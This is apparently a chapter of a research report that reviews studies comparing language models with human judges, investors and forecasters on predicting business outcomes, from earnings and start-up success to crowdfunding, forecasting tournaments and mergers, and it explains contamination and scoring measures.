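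*The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Yuehua Tang, Mingyin Zhu and Lopez-Lira, one of the researchers behind the random forest, gives more reason for caution about tests of this kind. It found that language models could recall exact past values of economic indicators, and that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not reliably prevent this. Models could also often identify the company in a disguised text. Bare accounts contain fewer clues than text, so this doesn't refute the 2024 result, but it makes it essential to test models on company results published after their training data ends.

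### Judges, economists and algorithms in Nigeria

Start-ups are harder to forecast because most have no accounts to analyse. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, studied a Nigerian government competition that received almost 24,000 applications in 2011. The organisers gave about 1,200 winners grants averaging nearly $50,000. Twenty judges with knowledge of Nigerian business, half of them chosen by the accounting firm PwC, scored the business plans, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The researchers then looked at how more than 2,000 applicants were doing three years later.

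Among applicants who didn't win, the judges' overall scores had no significant relationship with survival, employment, sales or profits, but their marks for "ability to manage", one part of the score, were related to all four. Among winners, those with higher scores had slightly more employees, but this relationship was no longer significant once McKenzie and Sansone allowed for the size of the grant. Both the scores and the businesses' results varied widely, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why the overall scores predicted so little.

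McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges with short formulas that economists had built from surveys of the applicants, and with three machine learning methods that could use 566 pieces of information. They fitted each method on 80% of the applicants and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each correctly predicted whether an applicant who hadn't won would be running a business three years later.

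| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | no better |
| Machine learning, worst to best method | 60.2–66.2% |
| Economists' two formulas | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| A puzzle test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |

A single reasoning test did as well as the best formula and slightly better than the best algorithm. Only about 200 applicants were held back for testing, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Still, the 566 pieces of information evidently predicted little more than the few that economists would have picked.

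The judges had a difficult set of plans to rank because earlier rounds had removed most of the weak applicants. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of those invited to the training that preceded the business plans, so education could no longer separate strong applicants from weak ones. The judges also didn't know the applicants' age or sex, both of which improved the formulas' predictions. But the formulas beat the judges even when McKenzie and Sansone removed those two facts.

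None of the algorithms read the plans, which averaged 13,000 words, because the researchers didn't have the text. A language model could read them and might find something the judges missed. But the judges read every plan in full and their scores barely predicted anything, so there may be little to find.

### Picking founders from anonymous profiles

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on picking successful founders from 9,000 profiles. Most of the founders' companies were American and started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile listed the founder's education, jobs and any earlier companies sold or taken public, but no names, places or dates. A founder counted as successful if the new company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public at a value above $500 million. By this definition, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

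Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that the model picked. The study combined them into a score called F₀.₅, which gives more weight to precision because a bad investment costs money. The table shows six of the nine models. The last row is a calculation for an investor who backs every founder.

| Player | Combined score (F₀.₅) | Precision | Recall |
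|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 20.9% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.2% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| Back everyone | 11.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the best precision, at more than six times the base rate, but it picked so few founders that its combined score was barely better than backing everyone. It identified about 24 of the 810 successful founders, a recall of 3%.

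Rick Chen and his co-researchers used the record of real investors as the human baseline. In the real market, 1.9% of such companies succeed. The start-up programme Y Combinator had a precision of 3.2%, and leading venture capital firms reached 5.6%, or 2.9 times the market rate. GPT-4o's precision of 29.1% is 3.2 times the 9% success rate in the test, and the study concludes that it did better than the leading firms.

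Precision doesn't rise and fall in proportion to the base rate, as the study itself warns, so comparing 3.2 with 2.9 is not quite right. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successes and, judging by its precision, about 3.9% of the failures. If it did the same where 1.9% succeed, its precision would be

(0.162 × 0.019) ÷ (0.162 × 0.019 + 0.039 × 0.981) ≈ 7.4%

The correction widens the model's lead, since 7.4% is 3.9 times the market rate. The bigger problem is that the investors never saw these profiles. They chose from the founders who approached them and had to compete with other investors for deals. Their aim was to make money, which they can also do with a company that sells for $200 million. Some also helped their companies succeed. The test may also have been easier than real investing. It counts a company as a failure if it had no sale, public offering or large later funding within eight years,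 so moderately successful companies seem to be neither successes nor failures.

Contamination is a particular danger here because the successful founders are often famous. Before removing company names and other details, the researchers tested whether models could recognize the founders in a set of 300 successful ones. DeepSeek-R1, without internet access, identified 17.2% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified 77.0%. In the final version, with those details removed, the figures fell to 1.3% and 15.1%.

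The extra details had also improved the predictions. When only the founders' names were hidden, GPT-4o's precision was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% without the extra details, and o3's recall was 20.6%, compared with 7.0%. Some of the improvement could reflect forecasting skill, since the fuller profiles contained more useful facts, but Chen's team suspected that more of it came from the models recognizing the founders.

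The remaining 1.3% matters for models that choose very few founders. It would be about 11 of the 810 successes, and DeepSeek-V3 correctly picked only about 24. If DeepSeek-V3 recognised founders as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, recognition could explain nearly half of its correct picks. This is a much smaller concern for GPT-4o, which correctly picked about 130. The researchers also read the models' reasoning in the part of the data where precision looked suspiciously high, and found no founder identified by name.

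### The 171 pitches

Kleinert and colleagues found that contamination accounted for much more of the result when they tested language models on 171 past pitches by new ventures. The models judged each pitch as an investment and predicted whether the venture would survive. The researchers compared the answers with the money each venture had raised, its later survival, and the judgements of human investors. They had registered their plans before the experiments, which makes it harder to select only the flattering results afterwards.

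The models' evaluations matched the real fundraising results well. The models also seemed good at predicting survival, but this was largely because their training text already covered some of the ventures. A company that survives for years leaves product reviews, job advertisements and news stories, while one that closes soon leaves little or a notice of its closure. A model trained on this text can predict survival without judging the pitch.

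A few recognised companies are enough to produce a respectable score. Suppose half of the ventures survive, and a model knows the fate of 30% of them and guesses the rest at random. Its expected accuracy is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%

That is close to the best results in the Nigerian study, and it involves no foresight. Researchers can detect this by reporting accuracy separately for ventures the model can identify and those it cannot. The human investors need the same check, since they may also have heard of some of the companies.

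The models may instead have predicted fundraising well because they had learned what investors like. Investors decide within weeks, based on much the same pitch that the model reads, whereas survival depends on customers, competitors and years of later decisions that are not in the pitch. Kleinert and colleagues also found that giving the models more context could improve their evaluations but could make them copy human habits such as following the crowd. Copying that habit would help a model predict what investors will fund, but could mislead it when investors are wrong about the business.

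### Longer horizons and rarer outcomes

Altman also tested his formula on older accounts. It caught 48% of the failing companies three years before bankruptcy, 29% at four years and 36% at five. The rise from 29% to 36% amounts to only two or three companies. The 48% rate is better than chance because the formula flagged few healthy companies. But it missed most failures that were three or more years away, and better weights probably could not have helped much. The ratios worsened fastest between the third and second years before bankruptcy, so earlier accounts contained much less warning.

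Earnings forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. In the study by van Binsbergen and colleagues, the random forest's average squared error was nearly three times as large at two years as at one, and the analysts' average overestimate was two and a half times as large.

Accuracy depends on the outcome being forecast as well as the horizon. A large company's earnings next year depend heavily on this year's, so any sensible method starts with a good estimate. A new business has no past earnings to start from. In Nigeria, even the best models could pick out only about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, where chance would give 10%. The models in *VCBench* forecast eight years ahead and still did several times better than chance, partly because some founders had already built and sold a large company, which is a strong clue. Exceptional success can therefore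 sometimes be predicted, but that clue is missing for first-time founders.

Most strategic decisions take years to pay off, and language models are hardest to test fairly over such long periods. Altman's formula has had the same weights since 1968, so the bankruptcies of 1999 were a fair test of it. A five-year forecast that researchers can score today has to start from 2021 or earlier, and current models have been trained on text about what happened next. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem by using live crowdfunding projects, but those closed within weeks. As a compromise, researchers could take a downloadable model whose training text ended in 2023, give it company accounts from that year but no internet access, and score its forecasts against what has happened since. This would be a fair test over about three years, though only of a model that was already out of date.

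## Ranking business plans and live crowdfunding projects

In 2024 Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim compared AI assessments of business plans with investors' assessments and found moderate agreement. In late 2025 Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde had models, managers and investors predict how much money live crowdfunding projects would raise. The best models clearly beat the managers and probably beat the investors.

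### Business plans by GPT-3.5

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) first tested whether a model could write a plan that investors would like. They randomly picked ten applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups €30,000, office space and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5, the early OpenAI model that scored well below the students in the battery game, only each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and it wrote its own solution, market analysis and sales plan.

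In February 2024, 250 Americans with investing experience each graded ten plans. For each plan, they saw either the entrepreneur's version or the model's, chosen at random and unlabeled. The researchers had a language model correct the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar so that writing errors wouldn't determine the result.

The evaluators recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions for the accelerator and about 62% of GPT-3.5's. Most of the difference came from the five weaker applications, which the accelerator had rejected. On a 100-point scale, the evaluators rated their likelihood of investing 5.9 points higher for GPT-3.5's versions of these applications. For the accepted applications, they rated it 0.8 points lower, which is close to no difference.

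The 2,500 ratings all concern the same ten business problems, so the study is smaller than it looks. The entrepreneurs had already found those problems, so GPT-3.5 didn't have to spot an opportunity itself. The evaluators said only that they might invest, without having to commit any money.

### How closely a model's scores match investors' scores

The second study tested GPT-3.5 as a judge. The researchers used the 138 text-only plans among the 731 submitted to a business school's start-up competition over ten rounds. Three to five venture capitalists or private investors had scored each plan. GPT-3.5 scored each plan three times on the same ten criteria, and the researchers averaged its scores.

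The correlation between the model's average scores and the investors' was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was similar for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so the scores probably didn't depend on training data about what had happened to the companies. Agreement was highest on the financial figures (0.57) and the team (0.46), and lowest on how innovative the idea was (0.21).

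Investors didn't agree much with each other either. In a footnote to the preprint, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim put the agreement between individual judges at 0.25, compared with 0.51 between the model's average and the judges' average. This makes the model look like a better match for investors than other investors are, but averages contain less random error than single scores. If two judges typically correlate at 0.25, the averages of two separate panels of four would correlate at about

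4 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.57

GPT-3.5 therefore agreed with a panel of investors slightly less than a second panel would have. A single investor's scores would correlate with the average of four others' scores at about 0.38, so the model agreed with the panel more than one investor would.

### Averaging the opinions of several models

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had AI models from five companies compare pairs of business models and pick the one more likely to succeed. AI wrote one set of 60 business models, and another 60 came from a competition. They varied the instructions and the role each AI model played, such as founder or investor.

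Single answers were unreliable because swapping the order of two business models often changed which one the AI picked. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model in the first set, picked the same business in both orders 80.9% of the time. In the second set, GPT-3.5 did so only 29.9% of the time with one type of instruction. Random choice would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing by position on the page.

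When the researchers combined the answers from all the models, roles and instructions, the result correlated at about 0.67 with human experts' judgements in both sets. Adding more answers helped more than adding variety. In the first set, the combined AI judgement picked the experts' favourite in five of ten industries, compared with two for non-experts. With six candidates in each industry, random picks would match in one or two.

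Averaging doesn't remove every source of unreliability. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) found that models' ratings also shift with the wording of the question, the background information provided and the method used to extract a score from the answer. A researcher who tries several wordings and reports only the one whose ratings best match the experts' could make a model look better than it is.

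### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement with investors is only useful evidence of accuracy if the investors are right, and even then it is weak evidence. Suppose investors' scores have a correlation of 0.2 with how ventures later turn out, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.52 with the investors'. The model's own correlation with the outcomes could be anywhere in the range

0.2 × 0.52 ± √[(1 − 0.2²) × (1 − 0.52²)] ≈ 0.10 ± 0.84

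This ranges from −0.73 to 0.94, so we can't tell from the model's agreement with investors whether it is an excellent forecaster or much worse than chance.

A model can also agree with investors because it shares their biases, such as a preference for a confident tone or a fashionable market. The judges' scores in the Nigerian competition predicted little, so a model that reproduced them exactly would have predicted equally little. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since a model that correctly discounted a market's popularity would score badly on this measure.

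Csaszar, Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite both studies as early signs that models can produce and assess proposals with a quality "rivaling that of seasoned professionals". Neither study measured the quality of the assessments. Doshi and colleagues could not have measured it in their first set, because an AI had invented the businesses and there were no results to check the assessments against.

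Comparing the scores with past results would solve this problem but bring back contamination, as in the study of 171 pitches. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde avoided both problems by using projects that were still raising money.

### Thirty live projects

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge money to a project, usually in return for an early copy of the product. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde chose 30 American technology projects with goals of at least $10,000, all launched after the models' training data ended. They collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and uploaded them to a public archive before the results were known. The campaigns closed between 1 and 29 November.

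GPT-5 summarized each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out names, pictures and the amount raised so far. The latest listed launch date was 15 October, so the campaigns had already been collecting pledges for over two weeks. Part of each outcome was therefore on the website, although the forecasters didn't see it. The researchers found that searching for words from the summaries rarely led to the original page.

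Nineteen language models each compared thirty projects in pairs and picked the one they expected to raise more money. Each model saw all 435 pairs in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, to reduce the bias towards one position that Doshi and colleagues had found. Before each choice, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words. The project with the most wins ranked first.

The researchers recruited 368 people with management experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the answers of 346. Each manager compared three pairs. To catch people who used a chatbot, the researchers looked for pasted text and implausibly fast typing, and hid instructions in the summaries that would make a chatbot use particular words. They then combined the managers' choices into a single ranking, so the result for managers describes a crowd, not a typical individual.

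The three investors were current students or recent graduates of a leading American MBA programme who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting or venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on camera, using paper materials. Each received $400, and the best performer received another $400.

### How rank correlation works

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the actual one. It is 1 when the orders match, about 0 for random guesses and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If no projects tie, the formula is

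ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of projects. Here is an example with five.

| Project | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8. The forecaster put eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order and reversed only A with B and D with E.

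Squaring gives large ranking errors extra weight. If the only error had been to swap the best and worst projects, the correlation would have been −0.6, with three of the ten pairs in the right order. But the measure ignores the amounts of money, so swapping first and second place lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they differ by $10 or by $400,000.

### Results of the tournament

The last column of the table shows value captured, which is the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, as a share of the money raised by the actual top five.

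| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Value captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Most of the GPT-5 models came close behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. The 19 models averaged 0.51, slightly better than the best investor. The two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked near the bottom among the models, although they did well on most other tests at the time. Larger models didn't always do better, since the smallest of three Gemma models from Google beat the largest.

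*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), the university's press release, reports that the best human chose correctly in three out of five comparisons. The study's detailed results give the figure as 67%, or two out of three, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

With only 30 projects, chance could explain much of a small gap. A correlation below about 0.31 isn't clearly different from guessing, so there is no good evidence that the managers' crowd or the weakest investor could rank these projects better than chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 0.55 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers (p = 0.001). The gap of 0.29 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

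Picking the top scorer from each side afterwards also favors the models, because the best of 19 models benefits more from luck than the best of three investors. But the same models did well again when the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects that closed in November and December 2025. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63. This confirms the models' skill, but it doesn't confirm the size of their lead because no people took part in that round.

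There seem to be no published results for models released in 2026.

### Two projects with most of the money

The managers' combined ranking was poor, yet its top five captured 85% of the available value, compared with 50% for the best investor. This happened because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer ($481,926) and a modular vacuum cleaner ($428,684), raised far more than the rest. Together they account for 78% of the money raised by the actual top five.

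A forecaster with both projects in the top five therefore captured at least 78%, while one who left out either could capture at most about 66%. This explains why the results fell into two groups, with twelve forecasters above 83% and everyone else at about 50% or less. The managers' crowd found both big projects, and the best investor missed at least one.

For an investor who can back five projects, this matters more than the order of the other 25, but the result depends on two projects. A forecaster choosing five at random would include both only 2.3% of the time, so the twelve successes weren't all luck. However, the forecasters may have liked the two for the same reason, which might have led them all to the wrong project in another month.

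The rank correlation has the opposite problem, because it gives a lot of weight to differences that hardly matter. Kickstarter collects the pledges only if a project reaches its goal, and 11 of the 30 did. The other 19 received nothing, yet 171 of the 435 possible pairs (39%) consist of two of these failed projects. One such pair was an app with $10 in pledges and another with $14.

### A rule that prefers gadgets to apps

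The study has no rule-based baseline, but readers can calculate one from its published list of projects. The thirteen physical products raised $1.27 million in total, and the seventeen apps, websites and other software projects raised $60,000.

Consider a rule that ranks every physical product above every piece of software and otherwise guesses. It gets 192 of the 221 mixed pairs right and, on average, half of the other 214:

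(192 + 107) ÷ 435 ≈ 69%

The rule's expected rank correlation is about 0.54, which is better than all three investors and slightly better than the average model. But it captures only about 42% of the value, because it can't identify which gadgets will be the big successes.

This comparison favours the rule because the rule comes from looking at the results. But the rule also does well on the second set of projects. It puts about 67% of pairs in the right order and has a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.46 to 0.51 for several models that the researchers examined more closely in that round.

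The best models evidently used more information than this rule does, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by ten percentage points on the first set. But the rule changes how to interpret their lead over the investors, because a forecaster could beat the best investor in this tournament just by knowing that crowdfunding backers like gadgets. Models were trained on a great deal of text about past campaigns. Investors learn to value software because it is cheap to copy and can grow fast, which may have misled them here.

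The wording may have made this worse for the managers. The models were instructed to act as an expert crowdfunding analyst. The managers' information sheet described the projects as start-up ventures and told them to choose the "more promising" one, although the question itself was which would raise more money. A manager who followed the sheet might reasonably have picked an app with little chance on Kickstarter.

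### How hard the people tried

The managers had about 15 minutes for the whole survey. Six summaries total about 3,000 words, which take about 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves three minutes to make three decisions and write at least 50 words about each. Many managers probably skimmed, and their result may reflect the conditions of a $7.50 survey more than how managers judge a serious proposal.

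Five of the most accurate managers could earn bonuses of up to $100, but the information sheet defined accuracy as how closely forecasts matched "the collective wisdom of the crowd". Anyone trying to win a bonus would therefore have guessed what other participants would choose, rather than how much money the projects would raise.

The three investors had better reasons to try, and they worked under supervision. But each investor produced one ordering of 30 projects, while each model made 870 separate choices and wrote roughly 261,000 words of analysis. Such thoroughness is a real advantage of software, and a company could easily buy it, but the study can't separate it from better judgement. Asking each model for a single ordering of all 30 projects would help separate the two and would cost almost nothing.

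The summaries are another possible source of bias. GPT-5 wrote them, and several versions of GPT-5 did very well at judging them. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the first round, so an advantage for GPT-5 models can't be the whole explanation. The summaries also left out the pictures and videos that real backers see, which people might have used better than the models. A second set written by a person would show whether GPT-5's wording mattered.

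"We are not saying that the 'chess moment' has arrived," Smelser quotes Csaszar as saying. The victory is not comparable to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because nobody knows who the champion of strategic foresight is, and three people at the start of their careers as investors are certainly not at that level.

### Mixing people and models

Averaging forecasts mostly didn't improve accuracy in the tournament, though it often does elsewhere because errors in different directions cancel out. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74 alone. An average of the three best models reached 0.69. The best pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, too small an improvement to rule out chance.

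Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a better model makes the result worse. Whether that happens depends on how similar the two forecasts are. When two forecasts get equal weight, the correlation of their average with the outcome is roughly

(first correlation + second correlation) ÷ √(2 + 2 × correlation between the forecasts)

The model scored 0.74, the investor 0.45 and the average of their rankings 0.67, which implies that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. If that correlation had been 0.2, the average would have scored 0.77, higher than the model alone. The investor was therefore a poor partner partly because the model had already made most of the investor's correct judgements.

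With these figures, even the best possible weights, rather than equal ones, would leave the combined result at about 0.74, so this investor's ranking added practically nothing to the model's. An investor who knew something the summaries left out might have added more, but the design ruled that out by giving everyone the same text. The researchers also combined only finished forecasts, without letting a person question the model or get it to revise its forecast.

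Repeating a model's forecast didn't help much either. In the second round, the researchers ran four of the models ten times each and added up the results. Three improved slightly and one got much worse, for an average change of about −0.01. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more answers brought the models closer to the experts. The results probably differ because each ranking in the tournament already rested on 870 comparisons, so most of the remaining errors were consistent ones that repetition doesn't remove.

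### Can a forecaster who extrapolates be a strategist?

Some scholars argue that good predictions are not central to strategy. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reject the idea that minds and computers are both information processors. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." They respond that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about what could cause something new and then act to test them.

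Felin and Holweg start with how children learn to speak. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. By their estimate, the largest language models of early 2024 had learned from 13 trillion words or parts of words, about 350,000 times as many. Children must therefore bring something to learning to speak besides the words they hear. They connect this with an ability to deal with the world in new and forward-looking ways.

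Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. Attempts at powered flight before 1903 had repeatedly failed, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have predicted another failure. The Wright brothers believed they could succeed because they had a theory of which problems they needed to solve, and they built a wind tunnel to get measurements that nobody had yet made. Felin and Holweg call this gap between what someone believes and what the existing data support a "data-belief asymmetry". They think strategists need it too, because competitors can also see a plan that the data already support.

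The tournament's researchers reply that the projects were new, so the results could not have been in the models' training data, yet the models still beat experienced people. The models' accuracy was related to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but not significantly to their scores on a test of broader knowledge. The researchers take this as a sign that good forecasts came from reasoning and not just from repeating familiar patterns.

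This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it covers only 19 models, five of them versions of GPT-5, and the exam scores alone explained about a third of the variation. A new project may also still be of a familiar kind. Preferring gadgets to apps, a simple pattern from the past, would have beaten every investor in the tournament. The researchers concede that Kickstarter may not require the theory-building that Felin and Holweg have in mind.

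Ranking other people's projects can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about work the founders had already done. Before a model could predict that a ring for controlling computers would sell, someone had to believe that people wanted one and build it. A method that earns a high rank correlation can also miss the one project that changes an industry. A forecaster in 1900 who bet against every inventor of a flying machine would have been right about almost all of them but wrong about the Wright brothers.

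But Felin and Holweg's argument doesn't prove that a machine can't form useful theories. It rests largely on how the models of early 2024 learned, mainly by predicting text. Developers have since also trained models to solve problems by trial and error, and an agent can collect its own data. In *CEO-Bench*, for example, the better agents worked out from their own sales records which advertising channels suited which customers. This was a modest experiment, since the designers had decided in advance what there was to discover. The aeroplane example also makes human thinking look better than it usually is, because most people who believe something against the evidence turn out to be wrong.

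The accelerator study came closer to testing the argument, since GPT-3.5 had to propose its own solutions. But evaluators judged those solutions by how promising they sounded, which tends to favour familiar ideas. In a better test, founders and models would propose ventures that good forecasters expect to fail. Each venture would get a small budget for an experiment, and researchers would count how many prove the forecasters wrong.

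## Forecasting what companies and governments will decide

The Kickstarter tournament tested how well forecasters could predict the choices of thousands of backers. Executives more often need to predict what a few people will do, such as regulators ruling on a merger, a rival's board considering a price cut or central bankers setting interest rates. There seems to be no broad comparison of AI and human forecasters on decisions like these, though narrower tests cover mergers and interest rates. In general forecasting tournaments, the best AI systems roughly caught up with top human forecasters in 2026.

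### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test made up of questions whose answers are not yet known, with new questions regularly added. A program writes the "dataset" questions from templates and later looks up the answers in public databases. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The "market" questions come from four websites where people bet on events or forecast them.

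The organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer it. A market question has one deadline, while each dataset question asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Until the outcome of a market question is known, the organisers score each forecast by its distance from the website's latest crowd forecast.

The human baseline consists of members of the public and superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting competitions. The superforecasters have taken part only once, in July 2024, when they were clearly more accurate than the best of the language models tested.

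ForecastBench measures accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

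Forecasters do best by giving their real opinion. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

by answering 80%. Answering 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, because there is a one in five chance of scoring 1. Answering 60% also raises it to 0.20.

### Level with the superforecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, listed GPT-4.5 as the best model at the time, with a score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data are compatible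 with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

The people and the AI systems answered different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on 57 market questions, and the market averaged 0.1003 on the same questions. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. Cassi's system has a slightly better score of −0.0220, but the margins of error overlap almost completely.

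The leaderboard converts these scores into an index from 0 to 100, which can be misleading because it also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8. By 11 August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their answers had not changed since 2024, and Cassi's AI system scored 76.6. On April's scale, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5, so AI had improved by about 5.7 points in four months, although the published index rose by only 0.8.

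Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although teams tend to be more accurate. It also objects that AI systems may just be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

The human forecasters also saw market prices, but copying them would not have earned a top score. Dominus calculates that a participant who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index, and one who submitted the latest price on the day would score 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed price. The evidence that Cassi's system beats the market is weaker, because with so many entries a few will look better than the market by luck.

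The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline, but there seem to be no published results yet.

### People against bots in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

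| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | –11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | –8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | –17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | –20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | –1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | –0.26 | No |

The best individual people still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. But de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was in first place in another contest on the site, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

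General models such as ChatGPT and Claude may not do as well as these specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that they are about six months behind.

Some of the questions are about companies. In spring, forecasters had to predict how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. But Metaculus breaks down its results by question format, not topic, and ForecastBench doesn't seem to publish scores by topic either. So we can't tell from their results whether AI predicts launches, dismissals and court rulings as well as it predicts, say, temperatures.

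### Mergers and interest rates

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to predict whether announced takeovers would go through. The outcome depends on several organisations, including regulators, the buyer's lenders and the target company's shareholders. Twelve AI agents research such things as the merger agreement and similar past deals. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on earlier deals then makes the forecast.

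The test covered 404 large deals announced between February and December 2025. There were no individual human forecasters, but investors' opinions are visible in the target's share price. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share, the shares would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed, and they now trade at $46. The price implies a chance of success of

(46 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 80%

The table shows Brier scores, weighted so that successful and failed deals count equally. Each score has two parts, and lower is better for both. The first measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often deals succeeded. The second measures how poorly a forecaster separates risky deals from safe ones.

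| Forecaster | Weighted Brier score | Error in probabilities | Error in separating deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on past deals | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| XGBoost, an older machine-learning method | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.153 |
| Share prices, adjusted using earlier deals | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.110 |

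All the language models separated risky deals from safe ones better than share prices did. They were weak at turning that judgement into a probability, and nearly all the benefit of the extra training came from correcting this.

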